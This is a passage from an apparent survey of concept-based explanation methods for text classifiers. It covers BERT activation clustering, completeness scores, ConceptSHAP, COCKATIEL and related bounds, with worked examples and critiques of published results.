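A third cluster would solve the problem here, but the right **number of clusters** is seldom obvious. In the example, the total squared distance is 1.64 for one cluster, 0.29 for two, 0.02 for three and 0 for five. Adding clusters can always reduce this total until each word has its own cluster, so the total alone cannot determine K. Analysts often look for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters help little, or compute a silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest. Both *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* and Durrani and colleagues tried these methods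 and found no reliable pattern. They settled on values between 600 and 1,000 by judging whether the clusters were too large or too small. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses 10 clusters per image class by default and lets the user change the number. Mean shift, the algorithm used in the 2018 study of phrases, does not require K, but the analyst must choose how wide a neighbourhood it searches.

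Clusters can also reflect word form, because clustering finds the largest differences in the activations, whether or not they concern meaning. Suppose the first four vectors in the example belonged to "boring", "charming", "bored" and "charmed", and the two dimensions tracked the endings "-ing" and "-ed". The arithmetic would be the same, and "boring" would share a cluster with "charming", although the two words suggest opposite labels.

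### What annotators found in BERT's clusters

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* applied agglomerative clustering to activations from the pretrained model, before any training as a classifier. The researchers started with 250,000 news sentences containing about 5 million tokens and kept about 210,000 of those tokens. They dropped words that occurred only once, function words such as prepositions, and words that occurred more than ten times. They had to reduce the number of tokens because the algorithm compares every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors make about 20 billion pairs, which need some 400 GB of memory.

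They divided each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters, and three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer, with example sentences for context. The annotators judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Some clusters drew distinctions that standard linguistic categories miss. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, and separated land, sea and flying animals. Another cluster combined "moms", "granny" and "aunt" with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's sex.

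The 87% is less impressive than it may look, partly because a cluster counted as meaningful even if its words shared only hyphens or a suffix. Also, unlike participants in the ACE study, the annotators did not judge random groups for comparison. The reported agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) probably overstates how far the annotators agreed with each other, because it compares each annotator with a consolidated decision that drew on their own answers.

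It is also unclear how many of the clusters are about meaning. Of the 174 labels the annotators used, 152 were semantic, but they were instructed to consider semantics first when naming a cluster. An automatic comparison of all 1,000 clusters matched 297 to a part of speech and 229 to a pattern of capital letters, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens fell into the category. A cluster can match both and also have a meaning, as a cluster of German place names would.

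Clusters of words that share letter sequences dominate at the input to BERT and become steadily less common in later layers. Grammatical categories are most common in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appear mainly in the final layers, so even those layers are not purely semantic.

The annotators also judged whether a cluster could merge with its neighbour in the tree. In 142 of 187 cases (76%), they said the combined group would also be meaningful, as with American and British rock bands. So with K = 1,000, the algorithm often split groups that people would accept as one. Whether to merge them depends on the purpose. In *ConceptX*, which presents a tool for annotating such clusters, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) give Hindu names and Muslim names as an example of neighbours that could be combined. If a hate-speech classifier treated the two groups differently,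 merging them would hide the difference.

### Clustering more text at lower cost

Discarding data to fit the memory limit can cause clustering to miss concepts. In an experiment on Llama 2, a large language model, Hawasly and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. This halved the data, and the share of part-of-speech categories they could find among the clusters of one layer fell from 56% to 29%.

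Nobody knows the correct clusters, so they needed another way to compare algorithms. They trained BERT to tag words with grammatical or semantic categories, assuming that its upper layers would then organise words by those categories. A cluster matches a category if at least 95% of the cluster's words belong to that category. *Alignment* is the share of clusters that match some category, and *coverage* is the share of categories that at least one cluster matches. The overall score is the average of the two. The table shows results for the final layer with K = 600.

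| Task | Algorithm | Word vectors | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| | K-means, same data | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| | K-means, all data | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| Semantic tags | Agglomerative | 223,000 | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| | K-means, same data | 223,000 | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| | K-means, all data | 797,000 | 68.0% | 67.2% |

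K-means did at least as well as agglomerative clustering on the same data, and better when given more. For parts of speech, it processed all 906,000 vectors with under 14 GB of memory and 9 hours of processor time, while agglomerative clustering needed 450 GB and almost 14 hours for about a quarter of them. Hawasly and colleagues also tried the Leaders algorithm, which merges nearby vectors before clustering the results. Its alignment was usually between that of the other two methods, but on a third task, detailed syntactic categories, it aligned better than k-means in two of the three layers they tested.

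The comparison is good evidence for using k-means to recover known categories, but discovery has a different aim. A cluster of plot complaints that mixed nouns, verbs and adjectives would fail the part-of-speech test, even if it were useful to someone studying a film-review classifier. Coverage is also a lenient measure, because one pure cluster of past-tense verbs is enough to count the whole category as found.

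K-means favours compact, roughly spherical clusters. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* reports that assigning new words to the nearest centroid of its agglomerative clusters gave inaccurate results because the clusters were irregular. K-means avoids this problem by definition, since each of its clusters consists of the vectors nearest to one centroid, but it may cut across the model's own groups if those are irregular. Yu and colleagues raise this concern and call for more evaluation of the less computationally demanding algorithms.

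*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes another way to avoid the computational demands of agglomerative clustering. An encoder network transforms each activation, the method replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder approximates the original activation from that entry. Words that share an entry form a concept. Each word still receives exactly one entry, so "dull" would again be limited to a single concept.

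### What training as a classifier does to the clusters

The clusters in pretrained BERT describe general English. Durrani and colleagues studied how these clusters change when a model is fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). They clustered activations from the same text before and after fine-tuning, with K = 600, in BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. The tasks were sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and natural language inference (determining whether one sentence follows from another).

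In the sentiment classifiers, many lower-layer clusters resembled those of the original model, but the resemblance disappeared towards the top. Few grammatical clusters remained in the upper layers. In BERT's final layers, fewer than 5% of the clusters still matched a part of speech after training on sentiment, compared with more than 80% after training on part-of-speech tagging. This suggests that the upper-layer clusters depend on the task the model is trained for.

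In their place, the researchers found many clusters with a polarity in the upper layers of the sentiment classifiers, and none in the pretrained models. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters likewise. The hate-speech classifiers showed the same pattern, but the inference classifiers did not. Durrani and colleagues suggest that inference depends on relations between two sentences, or on phrases, which clusters of single words cannot represent.

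Grouping by polarity makes the clusters better reflect what the classifier does, but it can also make them less informative. Because a word's activation carries context, an ordinary noun can land in a positive cluster just because its sentence is positive. The words in such a cluster may share no idea beyond the label.

Durrani and colleagues then tested whether the words in these clusters affect predictions. They placed a word from a polarised cluster at the start of a sentence with the opposite prediction and counted how often the prediction changed. The figures below are averages for the five most effective clusters of each class, and the ranges cover the last three layers.

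| Classifier | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 41–44% | 41–45% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, sentiment | 42–43% | 30–34% |
| ALBERT, sentiment | 69–77% | 70–74% |

For hate speech, adding a word from a toxic cluster to the start of a sentence changed up to 91.5% of ALBERT's non-toxic predictions to toxic, but adding a word from a non-toxic cluster never changed a toxic prediction. The researchers conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on trigger words. The sentiment results support this, since one added word should rarely reverse the sentiment of a whole sentence. The hate-speech result is harder to judge because some toxic clusters consist of racial slurs, and a moderator might well agree that adding a slur makes a sentence toxic. Testing words from neutral clusters would show how much of the effect comes from the added word's polarity and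 how much from having an out-of-place word at the start.

### From clusters to one prediction

Clusters describe the model as a whole, but a user often wants to know why it gave one review a particular label. Yu and colleagues' method, Latent Concept Attribution, links the clusters to individual predictions in three steps.

1. **Cluster the training data.** The method clusters word activations with Ward's criterion and includes the classification token, the start-of-text marker that stands for the whole text, as if it were another word. A cluster can therefore contain words, whole texts or both. To save memory, Yu and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than five times and kept at most 20 occurrences of the others, but they kept every classification token. They used K = 400 for film reviews.
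2. **Find the salient activations.** For a new review, integrated gradients (an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) scores each token. The method keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total score.
3. **Map them to clusters.** A logistic regression, trained on the clustered activations with their cluster numbers as labels, assigns each salient activation to a cluster. The members of that cluster are the explanation, and a language model can summarise them.

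The result depends on the layer. In one example from a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the most salient word at the input belonged to a cluster of favourable and unfavourable comparatives and superlatives. By the sixth layer, the cluster held mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. In the final layer, the most salient item is the classification token, so the user sees five texts chosen at random from a cluster of similar ones. For a negative review that BERT had labelled positive, the cluster mixed praise with criticism, which could alert an expert to a possible mistake.

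Yu and colleagues consider the final layer the most informative. In 95% of RoBERTa's 400 clusters in that layer, at least 90% of the members came from one class, compared with 12% of clusters in the sixth layer. For more than 99% of training reviews, the salient activation lay in a cluster whose class matched the prediction. The researchers take this as a sign that the method selects the right activations. It also means that a final-layer cluster may add little to the predicted label unless its texts share something more specific, such as praise for the actors.

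The mapping step is also weakest in the last layer. On held-out activations from BERT's sentiment classifier, the logistic regression chose the correct cluster 97% of the time in layer 5 but only 68% in layer 12, where the correct cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to activations lying close together in the last layer. Like "dull", many reviews may therefore have several plausible clusters but be assigned to only one.

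In a human evaluation, four annotators assessed explanations for 50 predictions. A majority judged the cluster related to the input in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. They found it helpful for 27 of the 28 correct predictions and 17 of the 22 incorrect ones. Agreement was modest, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.41. In a second study, annotators rated the method against integrated gradients and the concept method of Jourdan and colleagues. Its average rating was at least as good as both in 89% of samples, a figure that includes ties. Annotators also saw its output for three layers but only one layer for each of the other methods.

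To test whether the classifier uses the clusters, Yu and colleagues computed each cluster's average activation and subtracted it from the classification token's activation in the last layer. For comparison, they also subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task (RoBERTa) | Original accuracy | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster | Changed predictions | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
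| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Inference | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The differences are large, but the test is biased in the method's favour. An activation resembles the average of its own cluster, so subtracting that average can remove nearly all of it. If the classification token's activation were (1, 0) and its cluster's centroid (0.95, 0.05), only (0.05, −0.05) would remain. The head would then have almost nothing to classify, so we would expect accuracy near 50% on a two-class task. Subtracting a random vector leaves most of the activation intact, because in hundreds of dimensions a random vector points in an unrelated direction. Accuracy dropped less for inference, so subtraction does not always have such a drastic effect.

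*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses the method as a baseline but replaces subtraction with orthogonal projection, which removes only the part of the activation that lies along the concept vector. In the example, this leaves about (0.003, −0.052), hardly more than subtraction does. Subtracting the average of a different cluster in the same class would be a more revealing control. If the prediction changed just as often, the classifier would be relying on what all the reviews in that class share, and the original cluster would explain little.

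## Finding a set of concepts that accounts for the predictions

Subtracting one cluster from an activation, as Yu and colleagues did, tests only that cluster. An analyst could find ten clusters that each matter without knowing whether together they account for the classifier's decisions. Yeh and colleagues make this objection to TCAV and ACE, which identify concepts that raise or lower a class score but may miss other information that the prediction depends on.

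### When important concepts are not enough

The extreme case is a classifier that computes the "exclusive or" (XOR) of m concepts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose each concept occurs in half of all texts, independently of the others. Someone who knows about all m concepts can predict the output perfectly, but someone who knows about only m − 1 can do no better than guess, because the remaining concept is as likely to flip the output as not.

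A text classifier would behave like this if it labelled a review positive when it contained praise or sarcasm but not both. Sarcastic praise is hostile, and a sarcastic complaint can be affectionate. Let p and s be 1 when praise and sarcasm are present and 0 when they are absent. The positive score is then p + s − 2ps. Its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2s, which is 1 for plain reviews and −1 for sarcastic ones. Half of the positive reviews are plain praise and half are sarcastic complaints, so the TCAV score for praise is 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as no effect. Sarcasm gets the same score, so an analyst would discard the only two concepts the classifier uses.

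A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called the XOR case more pathological than typical, since some of the concepts usually give partial information. That is probably true of most text classifiers. But a ranking of concepts does not show how complete that information is, which Yeh and colleagues set out to measure.

### Measuring completeness

The method divides each text into segments x_t and scores every segment for every concept. If v_j is the vector for concept j, the score is the inner product h(x_t) · v_j when this reaches a threshold β, and zero otherwise. The method uses a threshold because a low inner product means only that the segment is far from the concept. It then rescales each segment's scores to unit length, which keeps the proportions between concepts but removes the scores' overall strength.

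A small network g turns all these scores, written s(x), back into an activation, and the rest of the original classifier, c, makes a prediction from it. Yeh and colleagues define the completeness of the concepts as

η(v₁, …, v_m) = (max_g Acc[c(g(s(x)))] − a_r) / (Acc[f(x)] − a_r),

where Acc is accuracy on held-out texts and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Completeness is 0 if the concept scores allow nothing better than guessing, and 1 if they allow the same accuracy as the full activations. In the XOR example, any m − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0, and all m have a completeness of 1.

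In the experiments, g has two layers and 500 hidden units. Keeping c fixed ensures that the measure applies to the model under study, and it reduces the computation. Replacing c as well, by training a new classifier on the concept scores, would give little information about the original one.

The definition compares predictions with the true labels, not with the classifier's own output, so a set of concepts can score well even if the predictions made from it contain different mistakes from the classifier's. Also, g receives a separate set of concept scores for each segment, so for four concepts and a review of 40 segments it receives 160 numbers. A reader who knows only that the review contains a lot of concept 1 and little of concept 2 has much less information than these numbers provide.

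### Learning complete concepts

Since completeness is measurable, an algorithm can search for concepts that have it. Yeh and colleagues learn the concept vectors and g together by maximising

log c_y(g(s(x))) + R(v₁, …, v_m)

over the training texts, where c_y is the probability of the true label y. The first term stands in for completeness, which is hard to optimise directly because accuracy changes in jumps. The second is a regulariser, an extra term meant to make the concepts easier to interpret:

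R = λ₁ · (1/mK) Σ_k Σ_{x_t ∈ T_k} h(x_t) · v_k − λ₂ · (1/m(m−1)) Σ_{j≠k} v_j · v_k.

T_k contains the K training segments nearest to concept k, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two parts.

The λ₁ term draws each vector closer to its nearest segments. People learn what a concept means from these segments, so they should resemble each other. The λ₂ term pushes the vectors apart so that the method does not find the same concept twice. Because it uses the inner product rather than its absolute value, it favours opposite directions over orthogonal ones. In a sentiment classifier, this could encourage pairs such as general praise and general complaint.

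The λ₂ part does not always prevent near-duplicates. In an experiment on animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts and then had to remove 17 whose inner product with another concept exceeded 0.95. When they left out the completeness term, the concepts learned from the same photographs were much less complete.

The user also has to choose a layer, a threshold and the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest starting from the layer closest to the prediction and moving back until the user is happy with the results. A second NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that happiness is subjective and asked how much the results depend on such choices, but later accepted their reply. The choice of layer is likely to matter especially for completeness, because activations near the output already separate the classes, so a few directions there can preserve most of the accuracy.

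### Sharing completeness among the concepts

Completeness belongs to the whole set. To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Their version, ConceptSHAP, gives concept i the importance

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ C∖{i}} [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where C is the full set of m concepts and S runs over every subset that leaves out concept i. The second bracket is the gain in completeness when i joins S. The weights make φ_i the average gain over all the orders in which one could add the concepts.

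Suppose that complaints about the plot have a completeness of 0.6 alone, complaints about the acting have 0.5, and the two together have 0.9.

| Order | Gain from plot complaints | Gain from acting complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, then acting | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Acting, then plot | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The separate scores add up to 1.1, 0.2 more than the pair's score, because the concepts share some information. ConceptSHAP subtracts half of that overlap from each concept's score. In the XOR case with two concepts, each has a completeness of 0 alone and the pair has 1, so each gets 0.5. ConceptSHAP therefore finds the concepts that TCAV misses.

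The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms. The importances add up to the completeness of the full set (efficiency). Concepts that always contribute equally get equal importance (symmetry), and a concept that never contributes gets zero (dummy). A concept's importance under the sum of two completeness measures is the sum of its importances under each (additivity).

These properties make the division fair, but a concept's importance still depends on which other concepts are in the set. If the method found two copies of a concept that would score 0.8 if found once, each would get 0.4, and a reader might mistake both for minor influences.

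### Four concepts for film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on IMDB reviews, using 37,500 for training and 12,500 for testing. The classifier was a four-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.9, and each segment was ten consecutive words. The method found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 in less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

To interpret a concept, they listed the segments nearest to its vector and counted the words in the nearest 500, leaving out very common words. They also tested the effect of adding five of those 500 segments, chosen at random, to the end of every test review. Before the additions, the average prediction score was 0.516, where higher scores mean more positive predictions.

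| Concept | Most frequent words, with counts | Importance | Average score after adding segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), movie (61), seen (55), film (50), awful (42) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), movie (39), make (25), too (23), film (22), even (19) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), see (16), movie (15), love (15), good (12) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), film (25), perfectly (19), wonderful (19), perfect (16), hilarious (15) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

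Concepts 1 and 4 are easy to recognise as outright condemnation and outright praise. Yeh and colleagues describe concept 2 as negativity expressed through words such as "not" and "doesn't". Its frequent words also include "2" and "1", which they interpret as very low ratings. Shi and colleagues' classifier had also picked up written-out ratings.

Concept 3 is harder to interpret. Its nearest segments include "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate" and a fragment about a character named Marie who has a crush. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it covers discussion of the plot without direct praise or criticism.

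A reviewer pointed out that adding any text at all might change the predictions, and the published paper includes a control for this. Adding five random sentences gave an average score of 0.498, so extra text alone has little effect. Compared with this control, segments from concept 1 lowered the score by 0.395 and segments from concept 4 raised it by 0.180.

The test confirms that the classifier responds to text near each concept vector. This is expected for concept 1, because any sentiment classifier should react to five phrases full of words like "worst" and "awful". Adding equally negative phrases that lie far from the concept vector would show whether the concept explains anything beyond negativity. The result for concept 3 is more interesting, because its segments raised the score by 0.096 even though they contain little open praise.

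Concept 1 moved the score most, but concept 2 has the higher importance. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 adds more to completeness because it helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 does not explain. This is plausible, but the figures may not be precise enough to support it. By the efficiency axiom, the four importances should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but they add up to 0.901. Rounding cannot explain the gap of 0.069, and Yeh and colleagues don't comment on it. The gap is more than twice the difference in importance between concepts 1 and 2, so their order is uncertain.

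With two equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a completeness of 0.97 means the concepts reach an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.9 for the classifier. The classifier is then wrong on about 10% of reviews and the concept version on about 11%. If they were wrong on entirely different reviews, they would disagree on 21% of the test set. They probably disagree on far fewer, because both use the same c, but completeness alone does not rule out 21%.

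### The earlier experiment on BERT

Shi and colleagues say that Yeh's team applied this method to BERT, but the published experiment used a convolutional network. The description fits the first version of the work, *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which explained a BERT classifier of film reviews. The two versions also differ in other ways.

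| | First version (2019) | NeurIPS version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and accuracy | BERT, 0.94 | Four-layer convolutional network, 0.9 |
| Starting point | Clusters of ten-word segments | Ten-word segments |
| Completeness based on | Loss after projecting the activation | Accuracy after mapping concept scores through g |
| Number of concepts | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| Sum of importances | 1.21 | 0.901 |

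The first version has no network g. It projects an activation onto the space that the concept vectors span, which removes the part at right angles to all of them, and passes the result to c. Completeness is then the share of the classifier's improvement in loss, relative to an activation of zero, that remains after the projection. The two completeness figures therefore measure different things, and 0.995 does not mean that the BERT concepts were better. Here too, the importances do not add up to the completeness, but this time their sum is too large.

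Yeh and colleagues also tried the reverse definition, in which they removed the concepts from the activations and measured how much less the predictions varied from text to text. The two definitions disagreed on artificial images of coloured shapes, where a set of concepts optimised for the second definition scored 1.0 on it and 0.0 on the first. Removing those concepts left the classifier unable to tell the images apart, but keeping only those concepts did not let it classify them either. A claim that concepts are "complete" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

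The BERT concepts look less like ideas than those of the later version. Most of the segments nearest to each vector share one word: "characters" for the first concept, "think" for the second and third, "watch" for the fourth and "after" for the fifth. Yeh and colleagues find some further pattern in the first four. For instance, segments with "characters" usually contain negative adjectives, and many with "watch" recommend the film. They report no pattern in the fifth beyond the word "after", but it still has an importance of 0.21, higher than that of the "characters" concept (0.13), and a TCAV score of 1 for the positive class.

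### Splitting activations into parts that add up

Jourdan and colleagues approach the problem from the activations. Their method, COCKATIEL, looks for concepts from which it can rebuild the activations, and only afterwards estimates which of them matter to the prediction. To approximate the activation matrix A by UWᵀ, as the first section outlined, it solves

min ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, with no negative entries in U or W,

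where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. This is non-negative matrix factorisation.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) for plot complaints and (0, 1, 2) for acting complaints. An excerpt that mostly complains about the plot but also mentions the acting might have the activation (2, 1.5, 1). This equals 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 2), so its row of U is (1, 0.5). Hard clustering would assign the excerpt to plot complaints alone.

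Because entries cannot be negative, concepts can only add to an activation and never cancel each other. Without this constraint, the method could represent praise as a negative amount of complaint, which would be harder to interpret. The constraint also tends to produce many entries close to zero, so each excerpt involves only a few concepts.

Jourdan and colleagues count a concept as present in an excerpt if the excerpt's entry in U is among the highest 10% for that concept. They report that this makes the explanations accurate and easy to interpret. It also means that every concept counts as present in a tenth of the excerpts, however common the idea is in real reviews.

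### Importance as a share of the variation

When Jourdan and colleagues mask the concept scores to estimate importance, the output is Y = c((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ), where the random masks M lie between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis:

S_i = E_{M∼i}[Var_{M_i}(Y | M∼i)] / Var(Y).

M∼i stands for the masks of all concepts except i. The formula measures how much the output varies when only concept i's mask changes, averages this over many settings of the other masks, and divides by the output's total variance. To save computation, the researchers spread the masks evenly over the range of possible values instead of drawing them purely at random.

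Two small examples show how the index behaves. For simplicity, each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25.

- If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the concepts contribute variances of 2.25 and 0.25. The indices are 0.9 and 0.1.
- If Y is the XOR of M₁ and M₂, changing either mask always flips the output, whatever the other mask is. Both indices are 1.

The total index therefore also detects concepts that matter only in combination with others. Unlike ConceptSHAP, it does not divide a fixed total among the concepts, and its values can add up to more than 1. It is never negative and does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

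The Sobol index has a more serious limitation for anyone who wants a complete explanation. It divides by the variance that the concepts themselves produce, so some concepts will always look important, and readers can't see from a bar chart of the indices whether the whole set captures little of what the classifier does.

Detecting combinations of concepts may also matter less here than it seems. Jourdan and colleagues cut the classifier after the only hidden layer of its head, which leaves one linear layer and the softmax. The class score before the softmax is therefore a weighted sum of the concept scores, so XOR-like effects cannot occur there. Combinations would matter more if one cut the model at an earlier layer.

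### Locating a concept in the text

A concept vector does not show which words of a review express the concept. Jourdan and colleagues find these words by occlusion. They first compute the score of concept k for a sentence i:

U_i^k = argmin_{u ≥ 0} ½ ‖A_i − uW_kᵀ‖²,

where A_i is the sentence's activation and W_k is the concept vector. They then replace one word or clause j with zeros, run the sentence through the model again and compute a new score Ũ. The influence of j on the concept is the difference

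φ(k, i, j) = U_i^k − Ũ_{i−j}^k.

For instance, if removing "drags" from "the plot drags" lowers the score for "boring/stupid movie" from 0.8 to 0.3, "drags" has an influence of 0.5 on that concept. The researchers colour each word by the concept it influences most, with darker shades for stronger influence. They chose occlusion partly because it needs no access to the attention layers between the words and the activation. The weights in those layers don't reliably show what a model does.

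As written, the formula fits one concept at a time, which can give a different score from the original factorisation. For example, if the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and a sentence has the activation (1, 1), the joint factorisation represents the sentence entirely by the second concept and gives the first a score of 0. Fitted alone, the first concept gets a score of 1. When concept vectors overlap like this, the colours may highlight words for a concept the factorisation did not find in the sentence.

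### Tests on beer and film reviews

The beer-review experiment in the first section matched discovered concepts with passages that annotators had marked. Its results can be compared with those of ConRAT, a self-explaining model also trained with only the overall rating as a label. The table shows results out of 100 for 20 concepts.

| Aspect | COCKATIEL precision | COCKATIEL recall | COCKATIEL F1 | ConRAT precision | ConRAT recall | ConRAT F1 |
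|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 67.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 34.1 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 24.8 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 36.1 | 73.3 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Average | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL's advantage comes from recall. Its concepts cover more of the marked passages, but on average a larger share of the text they select falls outside those passages. For taste, almost two thirds of the selected text is about something else. Jourdan and colleagues chose the best concept for each aspect by its F1 score on the same 994 annotated reviews they used for the results. The table therefore shows that a reasonable match exists among the concepts, but an analyst without annotations would still have to find it.

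The importance ranking was tested on film reviews by recording how the class score changed as concepts were removed from most to least important, and then as they were added in the same order. Over ten sets of 10,000 reviews, the Sobol ranking did better than a random order and much better than its own reverse. This is encouraging, but one would expect the index and the test to agree because both rely on switching concept scores off. The comparison also tests only the order of the concepts, not how much of the original prediction the full set preserves.

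Jourdan and colleagues named two of the three main positive concepts "the favorite movie" and "technically good/interesting movie". The third covers good comedies or family films. It is more specific than any of Yeh and colleagues' four concepts, perhaps because the excerpts are whole sentences and there are 20 concepts to choose from.

The researchers also applied the method to a simpler network, an LSTM trained from scratch, and found that a single concept dominated each class. One covered positive language in general and the other negative language. They conclude that the LSTM represents the task much more simply than RoBERTa does. That may well be right, but they extracted only 5 concepts from the LSTM and 20 from RoBERTa, and extracting fewer concepts makes them broader. Using 20 for both would have been a fairer comparison.

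They acknowledge that the names depend on who looks at the examples. They left it to later work to determine whether the explanations help people predict what the classifier will do.

### What reconstruction guarantees

COCKATIEL minimises the error in rebuilding the activations, while Yeh and colleagues maximise the accuracy of the predictions. The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 connects the two. They define a model completeness error, which is the smallest error that any function r could achieve when predicting the classifier's outputs from the concept scores E(h(x)). They prove that

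inf_r RMSE(f, r∘E∘h) ≤ RMSE(f, f_A) ≤ L · RMSE(h, D∘E∘h).

The first inequality holds because the reconstructed classifier f_A is one way of predicting the outputs from the concept scores, so the best way cannot be worse. The second is the inequality from the first section. If the decoder D rebuilds activations well, f_A behaves like the original classifier. A method that only reconstructs activations, such as matrix factorisation, therefore also limits how incomplete its concepts can be.

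This error avoids one weakness of the earlier completeness score because it compares the concepts with the classifier's outputs rather than the true labels. In the film-review experiment, it would have counted every disagreement between the two sets of predictions. It also allows any function r, so a badly trained g can't make good concepts look incomplete. However, nobody can compute the minimum over all functions exactly, so in practice one has to estimate an upper bound.

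Kůr and colleagues also examine when the contributions of individual concepts add up to a prediction. If the decoder and everything after it are linear apart from a constant, each concept contributes a fixed weight times its score. Its measured contribution is then the same whether we add the concept to an empty set, remove it from the full set, or multiply its score by the gradient. COCKATIEL's class scores before the softmax meet this condition. However, the contributions add up to the reconstructed classifier's output, not the original's.

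The researchers tested the guarantees only on images. They used a ResNet-50 network with 25,000 photographs per run and extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, including k-means, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. The bounds always held but were loose. The outputs actually differed by about a quarter of the theoretical limit when the network was cut just before its last layer, and by about a tenth when it was cut slightly earlier. Replacing the classifier's own head with a newly fitted one reduced the error by at most about 9%, so f_A was already close to the best they could find.

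The proofs don't depend on the type of data, so they also apply to text classifiers. It is unknown how loose the bounds would be for BERT or RoBERTa.

### Why a complete set can be unreadable

Completeness measures how much information the concepts carry together, regardless of how that information is divided among them. A reader, however, has to understand the division. Suppose one concept score, p, measures complaints about the plot and another, a, measures complaints about the acting. If we replace them with p + a and p − a, we can still work out the old scores, so no information is lost. But a reader would now have to make sense of "complaints about the plot minus complaints about the acting". In the first version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues note that completeness by projection depends only on the space the vectors span, which means that many different sets of vectors reach the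 maximum.

Two trivial solutions satisfy this measure. In a space of 768 dimensions, 768 random directions will almost certainly allow perfect reconstruction, and so have no completeness error. If only a linear layer with two classes follows the cut, the difference between the weights of the two classes is the only direction needed. Projecting onto it leaves every predicted label unchanged, but the resulting concept is just "positive", which restates the label.

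Readability must therefore come from other constraints, such as a ban on negative values or the term that draws each vector towards its nearest segments. These can ensure that a concept's examples have similar activations, but a reader sees only the words. The BERT concept whose examples share only the word "after" satisfied such constraints and belonged to a set with a completeness of 0.995.

In the later experiment, the most frequent word in concept 3, "movies", occurs only 19 times in 500 segments, compared with 168 times for "worst" in concept 1. The segments in concept 3 have no single word or obvious topic in common. Yet the published importance of concept 3 is higher than that of concept 4, which contains the clearest praise, such as "excellent" and "wonderful". Someone who kept only the readable concepts would have dropped concept 3, even though it appears to matter more than concept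 4.

Yeh and colleagues asked people to judge their concepts, but only on images. Ten participants saw four image patches from one concept and had to choose a fifth from three options. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for concepts found by k-means and 33% for guessing. The result may not carry over to text, because a patch of grass or an animal's head is easier to recognise than ten words cut from the middle of a sentence. Readers compared such methods on text only later.

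Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set is highly complete but its concepts make no sense, the classifier may rely on ideas that are hard to explain. The classifier may instead rely on ordinary ideas that the method has mixed together, as in the example of p + a and p − a. The completeness score is the same in both cases.

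## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

A method that extracts only 20 concepts may have to combine several ideas in each one. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of concepts, called features, but represents each activation with only a few. Researchers developed the technique mainly for models that generate text, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated ideas. It also works on a text classifier's activations.

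### From an activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into feature scores z, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into an approximate activation ĥ:

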